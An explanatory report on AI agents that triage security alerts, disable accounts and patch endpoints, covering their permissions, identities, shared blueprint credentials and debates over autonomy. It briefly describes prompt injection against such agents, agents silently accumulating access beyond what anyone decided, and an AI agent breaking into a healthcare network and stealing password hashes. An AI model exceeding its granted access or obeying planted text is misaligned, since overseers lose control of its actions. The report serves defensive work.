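# Security risks of AI agents that triage alerts, clean up identities and maintain endpoints in production

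## What the three kinds of security agent do

AI security agents are programs that use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to defend a company's live computer systems. They investigate alerts, remove access that nobody needs any more, and keep laptops and servers patched. Ordinary software has done parts of this work for decades. More recently, models have begun to choose some of the steps, and some companies let their decisions take effect before a person has reviewed them. Closing the wrong alert can leave an intruder undisturbed, and disabling the wrong account or isolating the wrong server can stop people working.

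### The systems they work on

An organisation's security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches its systems for attacks and responds to them. It works mostly from logs, the records that computers keep of sign-ins, network connections, programs starting and files changing. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects the logs in one place and runs detection rules over them. A rule might match twenty failed sign-ins followed by a successful one, and each match raises an alert. Somebody then triages the alert, which means deciding whether to close it or escalate it for investigation.

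The agents' changes take effect in other systems. Endpoint protection software runs on each endpoint, meaning any laptop, server or other device that people or programs use. It monitors what runs there and can stop a process, quarantine a file or isolate the machine from the network. An identity provider, such as Okta, holds the organisation's accounts and controls who may sign in to what. Some of the accounts are service accounts, which only programs use. Device management software keeps an inventory of machines, pushes updates and settings to them, and can remotely remove a program or wipe a laptop.

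Companies want agents to triage alerts mainly because alerts arrive faster than people can read them. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security staff for Prophet Security, which sells an AI triage product. The median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, and the median investigation took about 45 minutes. At that pace, investigating every alert would take about 75 hours of work a day, and 18% of the security operations centres (SOCs) had fewer than five full-time analysts.

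Vendors report different shares of alerts going uninvestigated as a result. Prophet's average is 28%. Its competitor Dropzone AI reports 55% in a survey covered by ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. Vectra AI reports 63% among 1,450 professionals, according to Techzine's *AI redt SOC-teams niet van ruis op de lijn*. All three companies sell AI to deal with the backlog, and they may well define "investigated" differently.

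### From an input to a change

A SOC triage agent starts with an alert. Suppose the SIEM flags a laptop on which a word processor has just launched a command-line tool, a common sign of a malicious attachment. The agent looks up who owns the laptop, what the command did, and how analysts closed similar alerts. If the finance department's reporting macro does this every Monday, the agent closes the ticket with a note. If the command fetched a file from an unfamiliar server, the agent opens a case and, where the company allows it, has the endpoint software isolate the laptop.

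Isolating a machine from the network is a form of containment, an action meant to stop an attack from spreading. It can happen with or without an analyst watching. Elastic, which sells a SIEM and endpoint protection, describes an analyst typing a request to isolate the machine behind a ransomware alert. The agent identifies the machine and shows the analyst its plan, and a fixed workflow sends the command. In another Elastic scenario, the machine is already off the network by the time the analyst gets the message.

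An identity cleanup agent starts from a list of accounts and their last sign-in dates. Suppose a contractor's account has not been used for 120 days. The agent checks the personnel records, finds that the contract ended in spring, and lists the applications the account can still access. It also has to check whether a scheduled job signs in with the same credentials. Then it either sends a manager a proposal to disable the account or disables it directly in the identity provider, so the next sign-in fails. Service accounts are harder to assess because one used by a program that runs only at year-end looks as idle as a departed contractor's account.

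An endpoint hygiene agent usually works from an inventory and a newly announced flaw. For example, a software maker discloses that older versions of its PDF reader let an attacker run code. The agent finds the laptops that still have an old version, tries the update on a small group, and checks that those machines still start and that the reader still opens files. It then has the device management software install the update on the rest. It may remove the reader from laptops where nobody has opened it for a year.

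Each of these changes needs its own permission, and the permissions differ a good deal in the harm they allow.

### How Elastic triages its own alerts

Elastic has published a fairly detailed account of the agents its own security team uses. Elastic says the system handles tens of thousands of alerts a month and that much of the system doesn't involve a model.

The engineers who write a detection rule also tag it with the checks to run when it fires. A workflow, which is a fixed sequence of steps in code, then runs them. For alerts from sign-in and cloud services, it makes up to 16 database queries to check whether the internet address behind the activity belongs to the company's known infrastructure. One query looks for a low-risk Okta sign-in from the same address in the past 24 hours. A single hit closes the alert without opening a case. Elastic prefers queries wherever they can settle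 the matter, because they take little compute and give the same answer every time. They are also immune to prompt injection, which is text planted in the data a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. But queries can miss attacks, and because the published Okta check matches on the address alone, it would also close an alert about an intruder working from behind an employee's connection.

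For the alerts that remain, the workflow gathers context from more than 20 sources: the owner's role and location, a week of sign-ins, other alerts in the past 72 hours for the same user, machine or address, and the outcome of similar cases. It puts this into a note, which every later agent uses instead of repeating the searches.

An initial triage agent then assesses the alert. The first line of its answer must give a verdict (true or false positive), a rating on a four-level scale from malicious to benign, and a confidence of high or low, all in a set format. The agent doesn't close alerts itself, but the workflow checks this line and closes any alert marked as a false positive with high confidence, typically within a minute of its firing and with no person involved. For any other answer, the workflow opens a case. Specialised agents for endpoints, cloud services and software-as-a-service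 applications investigate it, and a final review agent then writes the verdict into the case for an analyst.

Elastic claims that this cut a 30-minute manual investigation to under 3 minutes. Elsewhere in the same account, it gives the manual time as "15 minutes or more" for the alerts that the first agent closes. The two figures may describe different kinds of alert. Both come from the company that sells the software, and they don't measure whether the verdicts are right.

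Elastic reports that its agents' verdicts were at first correct only about 60% of the time, and analysts stopped reading the summaries because checking them took longer than doing the triage by hand. The team kept the same model but gave it more information: the instructions engineers had written for each rule, personnel data on people about to leave or newly hired, and 30 days of analysts' reasons for closing cases under the same rule. Correctness rose to 92%, and analysts can now accept a verdict and close the case with one click in Slack.

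Elastic counts a verdict as correct when it matches the reason an analyst gives for closing the case, so the 92% measures agreement with analysts, who can read the agents' summary before giving a reason. Alerts that close without a case have no such reason to compare with, so a missed attack among them would not lower the score.

Cost also shapes the design. In a comparison covering 36,822 agent conversations, Elastic Security Labs, Elastic's research arm, reported that triage cost $0.69 per alert with a specialised workflow and more than $3 with the alternative it tested. Elastic is more cautious with its customers than with itself, and version 9.5 of its product closes alerts automatically only if the customer turns that feature on.

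### How an agent differs from a playbook

SOCs automated their responses to alerts long before language models existed. They use playbooks, which are fixed procedures that an engineer writes in advance. For example, when the endpoint software reports known ransomware, a playbook might isolate the machine, block the address it was contacting, open a ticket and wake the analyst on call. A playbook can do damage too, but the same input produces the same actions, and an engineer can read the code to find out why. Its weakness is that it has no branch for an alert that no one foresaw.

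An agent gets a goal, the alert and a set of tools. The model chooses a tool, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next step. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a small version of this process. A fixed query first summarises the network logs around an alert. A model then picks from four prepared queries, may complete one more of its own, and selects keywords for a text search of the remaining logs. A second call to the model summarises the results. A third gives a verdict of malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation. The last verdict sends the alert through the loop again, at most once.

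The models were significantly more accurate with the workflow than without it. The test was narrow, using one web server, one half-hour during an attack, one quiet half-hour, and an invented alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour". But it covered a case in which the alert gives a playbook little information to use and most of the work is choosing what to look up next.

A company can let an agent choose what to look up without letting it choose what to do. Splunk, another SIEM maker, offers an agent that analyses findings and recommends an outcome but "never changes any fields on your behalf". In Elastic's isolation example, the model selects the machine and the workflow, while ordinary code carries out the command exactly as an engineer wrote it. Many real systems will probably be mixtures like this, with a model making the decisions and something close to a playbook carrying them out.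 The code guarantees that isolation happens correctly, but the model can still pick the wrong laptop. Practitioners disagree sharply about how much of that choice to leave to the model without approval.

### How widely companies use them in late 2026

Estimates of AI agent adoption in security operations range from 1% to 95%, depending on what counts as an agent. In Vectra's survey, 95% of SOC teams used AI agents or assistants "to some degree", but AI took on only 17% of the workload on average. Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* reports that in June 2026 the research firm Gartner put AI SOC agents that work across a company's tools at 1% to 5% of the market, and assistants built into a single product at 20% to 50%. Gartner also warned buyers about "agent washing", which means selling any AI feature as an agent.

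Between those extremes, the figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 practitioners for *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, a vendor-sponsored report from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of the respondents' SOCs, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence, found that just 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI, according to Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*. Strike48, which sells an agent platform, asked 100 security leaders specifically about agents for *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) and found that 36% were running them in production for a single use case. A sample of that size supports only a rough estimate.

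*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), another SANS survey, reports that 41% of organisations use generative AI for security tasks under strict policy and 39% use it informally with no policy. All 536 responses came from organisations already using AI or planning to. Bromiley works at Prophet Security, and SANS (2026) lists fourteen sponsors, including Google, Microsoft, Fortinet and Wiz. The tasks respondents named most often were analysing logs, explaining threats and writing code. An analyst who pastes a log into a chatbot counts towards the 39%, so the figure is poor evidence about agents that disable accounts or isolate machines.

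Fewer surveys separate advice from action. In Dropzone's survey, 39% of respondents used AI for "autonomous investigations", but a fully autonomous investigation can end in a report without the agent changing anything. A Dropzone executive told ITPro that the company's own agent is read-only.

The clearest split comes from Prophet's survey, where Kohgadai reports how far AI users let the software go:

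| What the AI may do | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Read-only triage | 13% |
| Recommend actions that a person then carries out | 44% |
| Carry out low-risk actions automatically | 30% |
| Carry out medium-risk actions as well | 13% |
| Act with no supervision at all | 0% |

If those shares refer to the 40% of respondents who run AI in their SOC, as they appear to, about 17% of the whole sample lets AI carry out any action by itself. The true share may be lower, because the company that ran the survey has a product to sell. Review is common even for verdicts. Among the AI users, 57% have a person check every one before the alert closes. Bromiley's respondents reported slightly more autonomy, and 7% of those using AI called their deployment fully autonomous, with very little oversight.

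These numbers cover only SOC work, not agents that clean up identities or maintain endpoints, and they don't show how many companies let such agents change anything.

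## The permissions they need and the damage each one allows

An agent accesses a live system through an identity, such as an account, that the system recognises. When the agent asks for a list of sign-ins or tries to disable an account, the system checks whether that identity has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The permissions therefore limit how much harm the model can do by choosing a bad request.

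Security engineers separate read access, which lets an identity look things up, from write access, which lets it change them. They also aim for least privilege, giving an identity only the permissions its task requires. An agent that investigates alerts has to read a lot but may need to change very little.

The harm from a wrong change depends partly on its blast radius, meaning how many systems or people one action can affect. It also depends on whether somebody notices the mistake and can undo it.

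Microsoft documents agents of all three kinds, so most examples here come from its products. Defender detects attacks and raises alerts, Entra is Microsoft's identity provider, and Intune is its device management software.

### Alert triage

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts work whenever Defender raises an alert of a supported type. If the agent classifies the alert as a false alarm, it marks it as a false positive and closes it without involving an analyst. If it classifies the alert as real, it leaves the incident open for an analyst.

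When an employee reports a suspicious email, the agent needs five permissions to handle the resulting alert. Four let it read Security Copilot (Microsoft's AI service for security teams), basic security data, details about emails such as sender and subject, and the emails themselves. The fifth, "Alerts (manage)", is the only write permission. The agent doesn't need the email permissions for alerts about cloud services and identities. Microsoft's list has no permission for isolating a machine or disabling an account, so an agent with only these permissions can't do either, even if it misjudges an alert.

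An agent with permission to close alerts can hide an attack. Suppose an intruder guesses an employee's password and Defender raises an alert. If the agent closes it as a false alarm, the intruder keeps the account and nobody complains. When an agent isolates a healthy laptop, by contrast, the owner phones the help desk within minutes and an analyst can release the machine. Reopening an alert takes one click, but a missed attack can last for weeks because nobody knows the alert needs reopening.

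A mistake in a suppression rule affects every later alert that matches the rule. Alert-tuning rules in Microsoft Defender close matching alerts automatically. The triage agent doesn't examine alerts that a rule has already closed, so Microsoft tells customers to turn off any rule covering alerts they want the agent to handle. If a team leaves an overly broad rule in place, neither the agent nor an analyst will look at the alerts it closes.

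Analysts can also teach the agent in plain language, though so far only about emails. After an authorised user saves a lesson, the agent uses it as supporting evidence when judging similar emails. A wrong lesson, for example that a certain supplier's invoices are always genuine, could affect many later verdicts. A lesson's effect is harder to predict than a rule's because the model weighs the lesson against other evidence.

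Containment requires more authority than triage. Microsoft (2026) announced the general release of Perception, a set of security agents that work together, at its Ignite conference in November 2026. Perception's Attack Investigation Agent reconstructs an attack and recommends a response, such as containing an account or isolating a device. Microsoft claims that Perception gives its agents least-privilege access and asks for approval before critical actions. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* adds that customers decide which actions need approval. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* notes that customers must also work out how narrowly they can set each agent's permissions. Elastic's product, as described earlier, can isolate a machine before the analyst hears about it.

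| SOC action | Permission | Harm if wrong | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | Manage alerts | An intruder stays in the system and nobody investigates | Reopen the alert, if somebody notices; the lost time is gone |
| Suppress a rule | Manage detection or tuning rules | Every later alert that matches disappears, including real ones | Remove the suppression, then search old logs for attacks it hid |
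| Isolate a host | Take response actions on devices | One person can't work, or everyone who depends on a server loses it | Release the machine; restart or repeat any work that failed |
| Block an address | Edit firewall rules or the block list | Staff or customers lose every service behind that address | Remove the entry and wait for devices to receive the change |

A permission to isolate devices may cover both a trainee's laptop and the server that takes customers' payments. The company has to restrict the permission to a group of devices that excludes the server. The effect of blocking an internet address is hard to judge, because many unrelated websites can share it. An agent that blocks the address behind a malicious page may also cut off a supplier's ordering system.

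### Why read access is also risky

Even read-only access is a risk, because logs often contain secrets that nobody meant to put there. When an employee types a password into the username box by mistake, the record of the failed sign-in stores it as ordinary text. When an administrator includes a password in the command that starts a program, the endpoint software records the whole command. An intruder who takes over an agent that can read those logs can read the passwords too, and may be able to sign in as somebody with write access.

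Logs also hold personal data. Sign-in records show when people work and where they are, and an email that an employee reports as suspicious may be a genuine message about their pay or health. Other security products also request broad read access. Trend Micro's *Trend Vision One Intune Device Permissions*, a setup guide for a conventional security platform, lists permission to read every user's full profile and every group's memberships and conversations.

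The agent can also pass on what it reads to people who shouldn't see it. According to Microsoft's *Vulnerability Remediation Agent*, the guide to an Intune agent that looks for unpatched software, administrators who can open the agent may see findings about devices outside their area of responsibility. For example, an administrator limited to laptops in Paris might still see which machines in Berlin have known flaws. An intruder who took over that administrator's account would see the same findings.

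An agent's connections may each look low-risk but add up to a larger risk. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. The agent can combine information from all four, perhaps without anyone having approved the combination.

Companies can reduce these risks by limiting an agent's read access to what its task requires, as Microsoft does when it asks for email permissions only for email alerts. They can also strip passwords from logs before sending the logs to the model, although a filter will miss some passwords. Neither measure removes the danger of prompt injection.

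### Identity cleanup

Microsoft's identity agents mostly propose changes. The Access Review Agent is for managers who must regularly confirm who still needs access to what. It reads details about users, groups and applications, then saves a recommendation with its reasons. The manager decides in a Teams chat, and Entra records the decision under the manager's identity.

Another agent works on Conditional Access, Entra's set of sign-in policies. A policy might require a second factor, such as a code from a phone, when somebody signs in from outside the office. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings* lists eleven permissions for this agent, ten of which are read-only. The other, `Policy.Create.ConditionalAccessRO`, lets the agent create a policy in report-only mode, in which Entra records what the policy would have done without enforcing it. This ability is off by default,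 and an administrator has to approve a policy before it takes effect. Customers who track changes in ServiceNow, a system for managing IT work, can have the agent implement a change automatically once somebody approves the request there.

Microsoft's Application Lifecycle Management Agent, still in preview, has more authority than its list of permissions shows. The list contains only read access, but the description of the agent's identity also mentions write actions such as creating and disabling applications. Disabling an application can affect far more people than disabling one employee's account, because nobody can then sign in to that application through Entra.

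A fourth agent, for identity risk, reads sign-in records and risk warnings to help administrators investigate. The permissions Microsoft lists for the four agents don't include disabling or deleting a person's account. The cleanup agent in the earlier contractor example would need more authority than these four to disable the account directly.

| Identity action | Permission | Harm if wrong | How to undo it |
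|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke sessions | End a user's active sign-ins | The person has to sign in again; a program may stop until someone signs it in | Sign in again |
| Disable an account | Change account status | An employee can't sign in, or a scheduled job fails | Re-enable the account and rerun missed jobs |
| Delete an account | Delete users or service accounts | The account's access goes too, and its data may follow | Restore it within the provider's recovery period; after that, rebuild it by hand |
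| Remove a group membership | Edit group members | The person loses everything the group gave access to | Add the person back, if a record shows which group it was |
| Change a sign-in policy | Edit sign-in policies | Staff and administrators can't sign in, or intruders can sign in more easily | Restore the old policy, possibly through an emergency account |

The table partly explains why administrators often disable an account before deleting it. A disabled account keeps its group memberships and access rights, so both work again when it is re-enabled. A new account with the same name as a deleted one usually doesn't inherit them, because the systems recognise accounts by an internal number. Techzine's *Microsoft secures AI agents with Defender, Entra, and Purview* reported in March 2026 that Microsoft's Entra Backup and Recovery was in preview. A backup can restore a deleted record, but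 it doesn't rerun the jobs that failed while the account was missing.

Editing a sign-in policy can do more damage than any other identity change in the table because a single edit can apply to the whole company. If an agent changes the policy to require a second factor that nobody has set up, it may also lock out the administrators who could reverse the edit.

### Accounts that only look unused

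An account's last sign-in is a poor guide to whether anyone needs it. Suppose a payroll program signs in once a year, in January, to produce employees' tax statements. If the company counts an account as unused after 120 days, the payroll account meets that definition in May. The agent proposes disabling it, and a manager who doesn't recognise the name agrees in June. The following January, the program can't sign in and the statements aren't produced. If the company also deletes accounts that have been disabled for 30 days, the account and its permissions no longer exist by then.

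The agent may not have the evidence to avoid this mistake. If the company keeps sign-in records for only 90 days, an account used only in January looks the same in June as one that has never been used.

Emergency accounts are an even harder case. Many companies keep one or two "break-glass" accounts for when normal sign-in fails, for example because the service that sends second-factor codes is down. These accounts need high privileges and an exemption from some sign-in rules, and they should sit idle for years. They therefore look like the most urgent accounts to remove when an agent searches for dormant accounts with too much access.

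Microsoft lets customers protect emergency accounts from its Conditional Access agent with a written instruction. One of its sample instructions tells the agent to exclude the "Break Glass" group from any policy requiring multifactor authentication. Entra checks that the group exists, but the instruction is part of the prompt the model receives. In separate advice on agent permissions, Microsoft warns against relying on prompts instead of hard limits on authorisation. In this case, an administrator's approval provides a second check. An agent that can disable accounts on its own is safer if its identity has no permission to change the emergency accounts.

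Payroll accounts need a different precaution, because the company does eventually want to remove the ones nobody needs. It can record an owner and a purpose for every service account, and it can disable an account and wait to see whether anything breaks before deleting it. If the account runs a yearly job, that wait has to last more than a year.

### Endpoint hygiene

Microsoft's Vulnerability Remediation Agent, available only to a small group of customers, finds devices with known flaws, ranks the flaws by severity and by how many devices have them, and writes step-by-step instructions for fixing them in Intune. An administrator then makes the changes. The agent needs only read-only roles in Intune and Defender, but it normally runs under the account of the administrator who set it up. If that administrator can also wipe laptops, the agent runs under an account with far more power than it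 needs.

Microsoft also had an agent that could make a change itself. According to Microsoft's *Device Offboarding Agent*, the agent looked for devices that a company had retired, wiped or deleted in Intune in the previous 30 days but that still had a record in Entra. It disabled the record if an administrator approved. An administrator could run the agent with read-only roles but needed a separate "Disable devices" permission to act on its findings. As with sign-in policies, customers could write exceptions in plain language, such as leaving executives' devices alone. Microsoft withdrew the agent on 1 June 2026 and told customers to return to Intune's existing tools.

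Neither Intune agent had a stop button, so an administrator who started a run had to let it finish. Microsoft warns that its Conditional Access agent can't be stopped during a run either. This matters little while an agent only writes suggestions, but an agent that installed updates with no way to stop it could repeat one error on every device on its list.

Business Standard reports that Perception, a newer product, includes a preview feature called vulnerability shielding, which protects a vulnerable system before a software update is available. It can do this by changing network access and permissions, so a mistake could cut off a service that people need, as isolating the wrong server would.

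An agent that installs updates through Intune would probably need write access similar to that of conventional patching tools. Patch My PC's *Permissions Required for Intune Apps* lists `DeviceManagementServiceConfig.ReadWrite.All`, which lets the tool change Intune service settings. Patch My PC warns that the tool will have trouble updating deployments if a customer removes this permission. Trend Micro asks for permission to read and write Intune apps, including which groups receive them. A company may want an agent to update only its PDF reader, but permission to write apps can cover every app that Intune manages.

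| Endpoint action | Permission | Harm if wrong | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch software | Deploy updates | A program stops working, or machines don't start | Roll back the update; repair machines that won't start by hand |
| Uninstall software | Remove applications | Staff lose a tool, its settings or their protection against attacks | Reinstall it and restore its settings from a backup |
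| Quarantine a file | Take response actions on devices | A program that needs the file fails, perhaps on every machine | Restore the file from quarantine |
| Change a configuration | Edit device settings | Devices lose a function or their network connection | Send the old setting, if the devices can still receive it |
| Wipe a device | Erase devices remotely | The user loses all data that has no backup | Set the device up again; files without a backup are gone |

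Some mistakes also disable the tool normally used to correct them. If an agent changes a firewall setting so that laptops can't reach Intune, administrators can't use Intune to restore the old setting. A computer that won't start after an update can't receive a fix through Intune either, so a technician may have to visit each one. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update stopped Windows computers around the world from starting. Isolating a computer from the network is usually easier to reverse because the endpoint software normally keeps its own connection open.

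Permission to run scripts can cover nearly everything in the table. Case Western Reserve University's guide to Intune roles, *Custom Role Permissions Category explanations*, calls read access to one group of devices "Safe for helpdesk roles" but rates running scripts on them "Highly sensitive". A script is a small program, so an agent that can write and run any script can uninstall software, change settings and delete files without a separate permission for each.

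### How permissions grow

Even if a company starts with narrow permissions, they tend to widen. In July 2026, Microsoft described a pattern in which a team first gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, because that is quick and the agent only has to look things up. Later the team asks the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. The team grants broader access than the fix requires instead of redesigning the role, and few teams go back to check.

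Suppose an agent reports servers where a backup program has stopped. To fix this, it needs permission to restart that one program on those servers. The administrator finds no ready-made role that narrow, so she gives the agent a role that can change anything on any server. The agent restarts the backup program correctly for months, and everyone forgets that it can also change everything else.

Microsoft's own agents are also gaining authority. Its triage agent began with phishing emails and now handles some cloud and identity alerts too. Microsoft claims that Perception's Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. Each new type of alert that an agent can close is another kind of attack it could wrongly dismiss, even if the name of its permission stays the same. The Vulnerability Remediation Agent now only proposes fixes, but Microsoft says its "ultimate vision"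 is to automate the whole process, which would require write access to the devices.

Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for finding a problem and for fixing it, and extra approval for high-impact actions such as deleting data or changing privileges. When a team gives an agent a new task, it should approve the agent's permissions again, reviewing them together as well as individually. Microsoft's *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl* adds that every agent should have a human sponsor who reviews its permissions and checks that the company still needs the agent. Without these checks, agents risk what Microsoft calls "silent privilege accumulation".

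This advice is sensible, but a busy team can easily put off the work it takes. The team has to add missing permissions because the agent visibly fails without them, but it can overlook excess ones because the agent works well until something goes wrong.

### Whose identity an agent uses

An agent can run under an employee's account or its own identity. Microsoft's documentation specifies which one some of the agents in this section use, as shown below.

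| Agent | Acts or proposes | Identity it runs under |
|---|---|---|
| Security Alert Triage | Closes false alarms itself; leaves real attacks to analysts | Its own, or a user account that the customer connects |
| Access Review | Proposes | Its own; the final decision uses the reviewer's |
| Conditional Access Optimization | Proposes; can create report-only policies if the customer allows it | Its own in new installations; older ones may still use a person's |
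| Application Lifecycle Management | Proposes; also has write access to create and disable applications | Its own |
| Identity Risk Management | Proposes | Its own |
| Vulnerability Remediation | Proposes | By default, the administrator who set it up |
| Device Offboarding (withdrawn) | Disabled device records after approval | The administrator who set it up |

When an agent uses an employee's account, its actions are hard to tell from the employee's. As PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* explains, the activity looks to security tools like an authorised user doing an authorised task. The account an agent uses can also change by accident. When somebody clicks the button to renew the Vulnerability Remediation Agent's sign-in, the agent starts using that person's credentials. If a junior administrator set it up and a senior colleague renews the sign-in, the agent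 may gain access that nobody decided to give it.

Giving an agent its own identity lets a company see in the logs what the agent did, and disable it without locking out an employee. The company can also give the agent a role limited to one job. For example, a triage agent's only write permission could be to manage alerts.

The damage a thief can do with an agent's credentials depends on how long they work, as well as on the agent's role. A stolen password may work for years, whereas a token, a digital pass that a system issues after sign-in, can expire within an hour or so. Permissions can also be temporary. Under just-in-time access, an identity normally has only minimal rights and receives more for one task. Microsoft recommends that an agent keep the same identity but receive extra permissions only for as long as a task needs them.

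Two of Microsoft's own agents work most reliably with permanent permissions when they run under a user account. The triage agent has to run in the background for long periods, so a user account connected to it can't use Privileged Identity Management, the Entra feature that grants people extra rights on demand. Microsoft advises giving that account a distant expiry date instead. It also warns customers not to set up the Conditional Access agent from an account whose rights are granted on demand, because the agent may then fail to sign in. Customers can avoid connecting a user account by choosing an agent identity, which Microsoft recommends for the triage agent and uses by default in new installations of the Conditional Access agent. In November 2026, Microsoft announced more controls, including task-specific permissions that expire, but Business Standard reports that some of these features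 are still in limited preview.

In a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, only 11% said they automatically block an agent that exceeds its job, PYMNTS reports. Another 38% wait for a person to approve the action, and 24% just log it. The survey covers AI agents in general, not only those that do security work.

### One credential for many agents

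Separate agent identities give less protection if one credential can be used to sign in to all of them. Entra creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint. *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (Compass Security, 2026) explains that the blueprint holds the credentials, while each agent identity holds its own permissions. An agent signs in through its blueprint.

*Entra Agent ID* (2026), a series of articles by the monitoring software vendor Datadog, explains that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can act as every agent created from it. A blueprint can have agents in several tenants (organisations' own Entra environments) at once, with up to 250 agent identities in each.

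Suppose a company makes its triage, cleanup and patching agents from the same blueprint. The triage agent can only manage alerts, the cleanup agent can only disable accounts, and the patching agent can only deploy software. An intruder who controls the blueprint gets all three permissions, and could deploy malicious software, close the alerts it sets off and disable the accounts of the people trying to respond. Separate blueprints would limit what one stolen credential could do, but would give the company more credentials to protect.

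In this design, individual agents have no credentials of their own, so an attacker can't take one over by adding a new password to it. The company therefore has fewer places to guard, but a failure in one of them does more damage.

A blueprint can also pass permissions down to its agents. According to Datadog, the inherited permissions don't show up on the individual agent's record, so an administrator who reviews agents one at a time may underestimate what they can do. Entra prevents agents from holding some of the most powerful roles, including Global Administrator, which controls the whole tenant, but allows others, such as Exchange Administrator, which controls the company's email. In the July article of the series, Datadog reported that an agent could still receive permission to change any user's sign-in credentials. An intruder who took over such an agent could try to use that permission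 to reach accounts more powerful than the agent's own.

The permissions of people who manage agents also need limits. The security company Silverfort found that the Entra role for managing agent identities also gave control over some accounts unrelated to agents. According to ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026), an attacker with that role could have taken over the whole tenant. Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft finished fixing it by 9 April. The power of a blueprint's credential, by contrast, comes from how Entra signs agents in.

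Datadog bases its warning mainly on how Entra works, not on a count of real attacks, so it doesn't show how often anyone exploits the weakness. Compass Security also describes the split between credentials and permissions, so the basic mechanism is fairly well established.

Datadog mainly advises restricting who can add credentials to a blueprint and watching the logs for new credentials. It also recommends certificates or federated credentials, which rely on another trusted system to confirm an identity, over password-like secrets, which people easily leave in code. Administrators can disable a suspicious agent or blueprint in Entra, but Microsoft's automatic detection of risky agents was still offline in July 2026.

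These steps protect only the blueprints that a company controls. When a customer uses an agent built from another company's blueprint, the publisher keeps the credentials. An intruder who breaks into the publisher's tenant may then be able to act as the agent in the customer's tenant. Datadog therefore suggests that customers build their own version of the blueprint where possible. Otherwise, they should treat any permission they give the agent as also given to its publisher.

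## Four views on how much agents should do without approval

An agent's authority is the set of changes its permissions allow. Its autonomy is the extent to which it may make those changes without approval. Two companies can both give a triage agent permission to isolate laptops, but one may let the agent do so on its own while the other requires an analyst's approval first.

Some practitioners want agents to stop attacks immediately, while others want a person to approve any action that might interrupt work. A middle position gives agents less autonomy the more harm an action could do. Engineers who distrust the model would rather restrict it to a short list of actions that ordinary software checks and carries out. Many of these people work for companies that sell what they recommend, although that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

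### Contain the threat at once

The main argument for acting without approval is that attackers move faster than people can respond. CrowdStrike, which sells endpoint protection, defines breakout time as the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal groups' breakout time averaged 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 minutes in 2024, and that the fastest was 27 seconds. ReliaQuest, which sells threat detection, found an average of 34 minutes among its own customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*.

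An intruder moving at the average speed would reach a second machine before an analyst finished the 45-minute median investigation in Prophet's survey, and isolating the first machine would then no longer stop the attack. Analysts probably have even less time than the average, because it is measured from when the intruder gets in, which may be some time before any alert. Both averages come from intrusions the vendors themselves observed and may not represent attacks in general.

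Some recent attacks leave even less time. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an AI agent's intrusion into the network of an Argentine healthcare organisation. The agent switched to another method 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes after that, it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack) from the server that manages the organisation's accounts. CrowdStrike, which investigated the case, is moving away from breakout time as a measure, and the industry hasn't agreed on a replacement.

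A shortage of analysts adds to the problem. A 2026 study by Microsoft and the research firm Omdia found that 42% of alerts went uninvestigated because teams lacked the capacity. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A SOC with fewer than five full-time analysts may well have nobody on duty at night to approve an agent's actions.

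The backlog is a better reason to let an agent investigate and close alerts than to let it isolate machines. If nobody would have read an alert, the company loses little when an agent wrongly closes it. But the agent also closes alerts that an analyst would have read, and a mistake there can make the team miss an attack it would have caught.

Microsoft argues most forcefully for speed. Its *The agentic SOC* states, "If defense depends on human intervention to begin, defense will always feel asymmetrical." Scott Woodgate, who manages Microsoft's threat protection business, says in City AM's *Microsoft pushes AI agents in cyber security amid growing threats* that a security team working by hand is sometimes "just not fast enough anymore". Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells cyber defence services, reaches a similar conclusion in a report covered by ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report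 Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats*. It wants companies' staff to approve certain actions, such as isolating a compromised system or revoking suspicious access, before an attack so that software can then take them automatically within set thresholds.

Microsoft already sells something close to this. Its automatic attack disruption, introduced in 2023, isolates endpoints, disables compromised accounts and blocks malicious internet addresses while an attack is under way. Microsoft claims it disrupts attacks such as ransomware in three minutes on average and contains tens of thousands of attacks a month.

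Microsoft recommends full automation for every group of devices. An administrator who chooses the "Semi" level instead may expect to approve each step, but attack disruption can still act without approval. Excluding a group of devices requires a separate setting, which Microsoft advises using only for a limited number of machines. Once staff have finished investigating, they can release a contained device or re-enable a disabled account, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*.

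Other automation can also undo the containment. Some companies run a script that regularly checks whether every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that if Defender disables an account during an attack, such a script could turn it back on before the attack is over.

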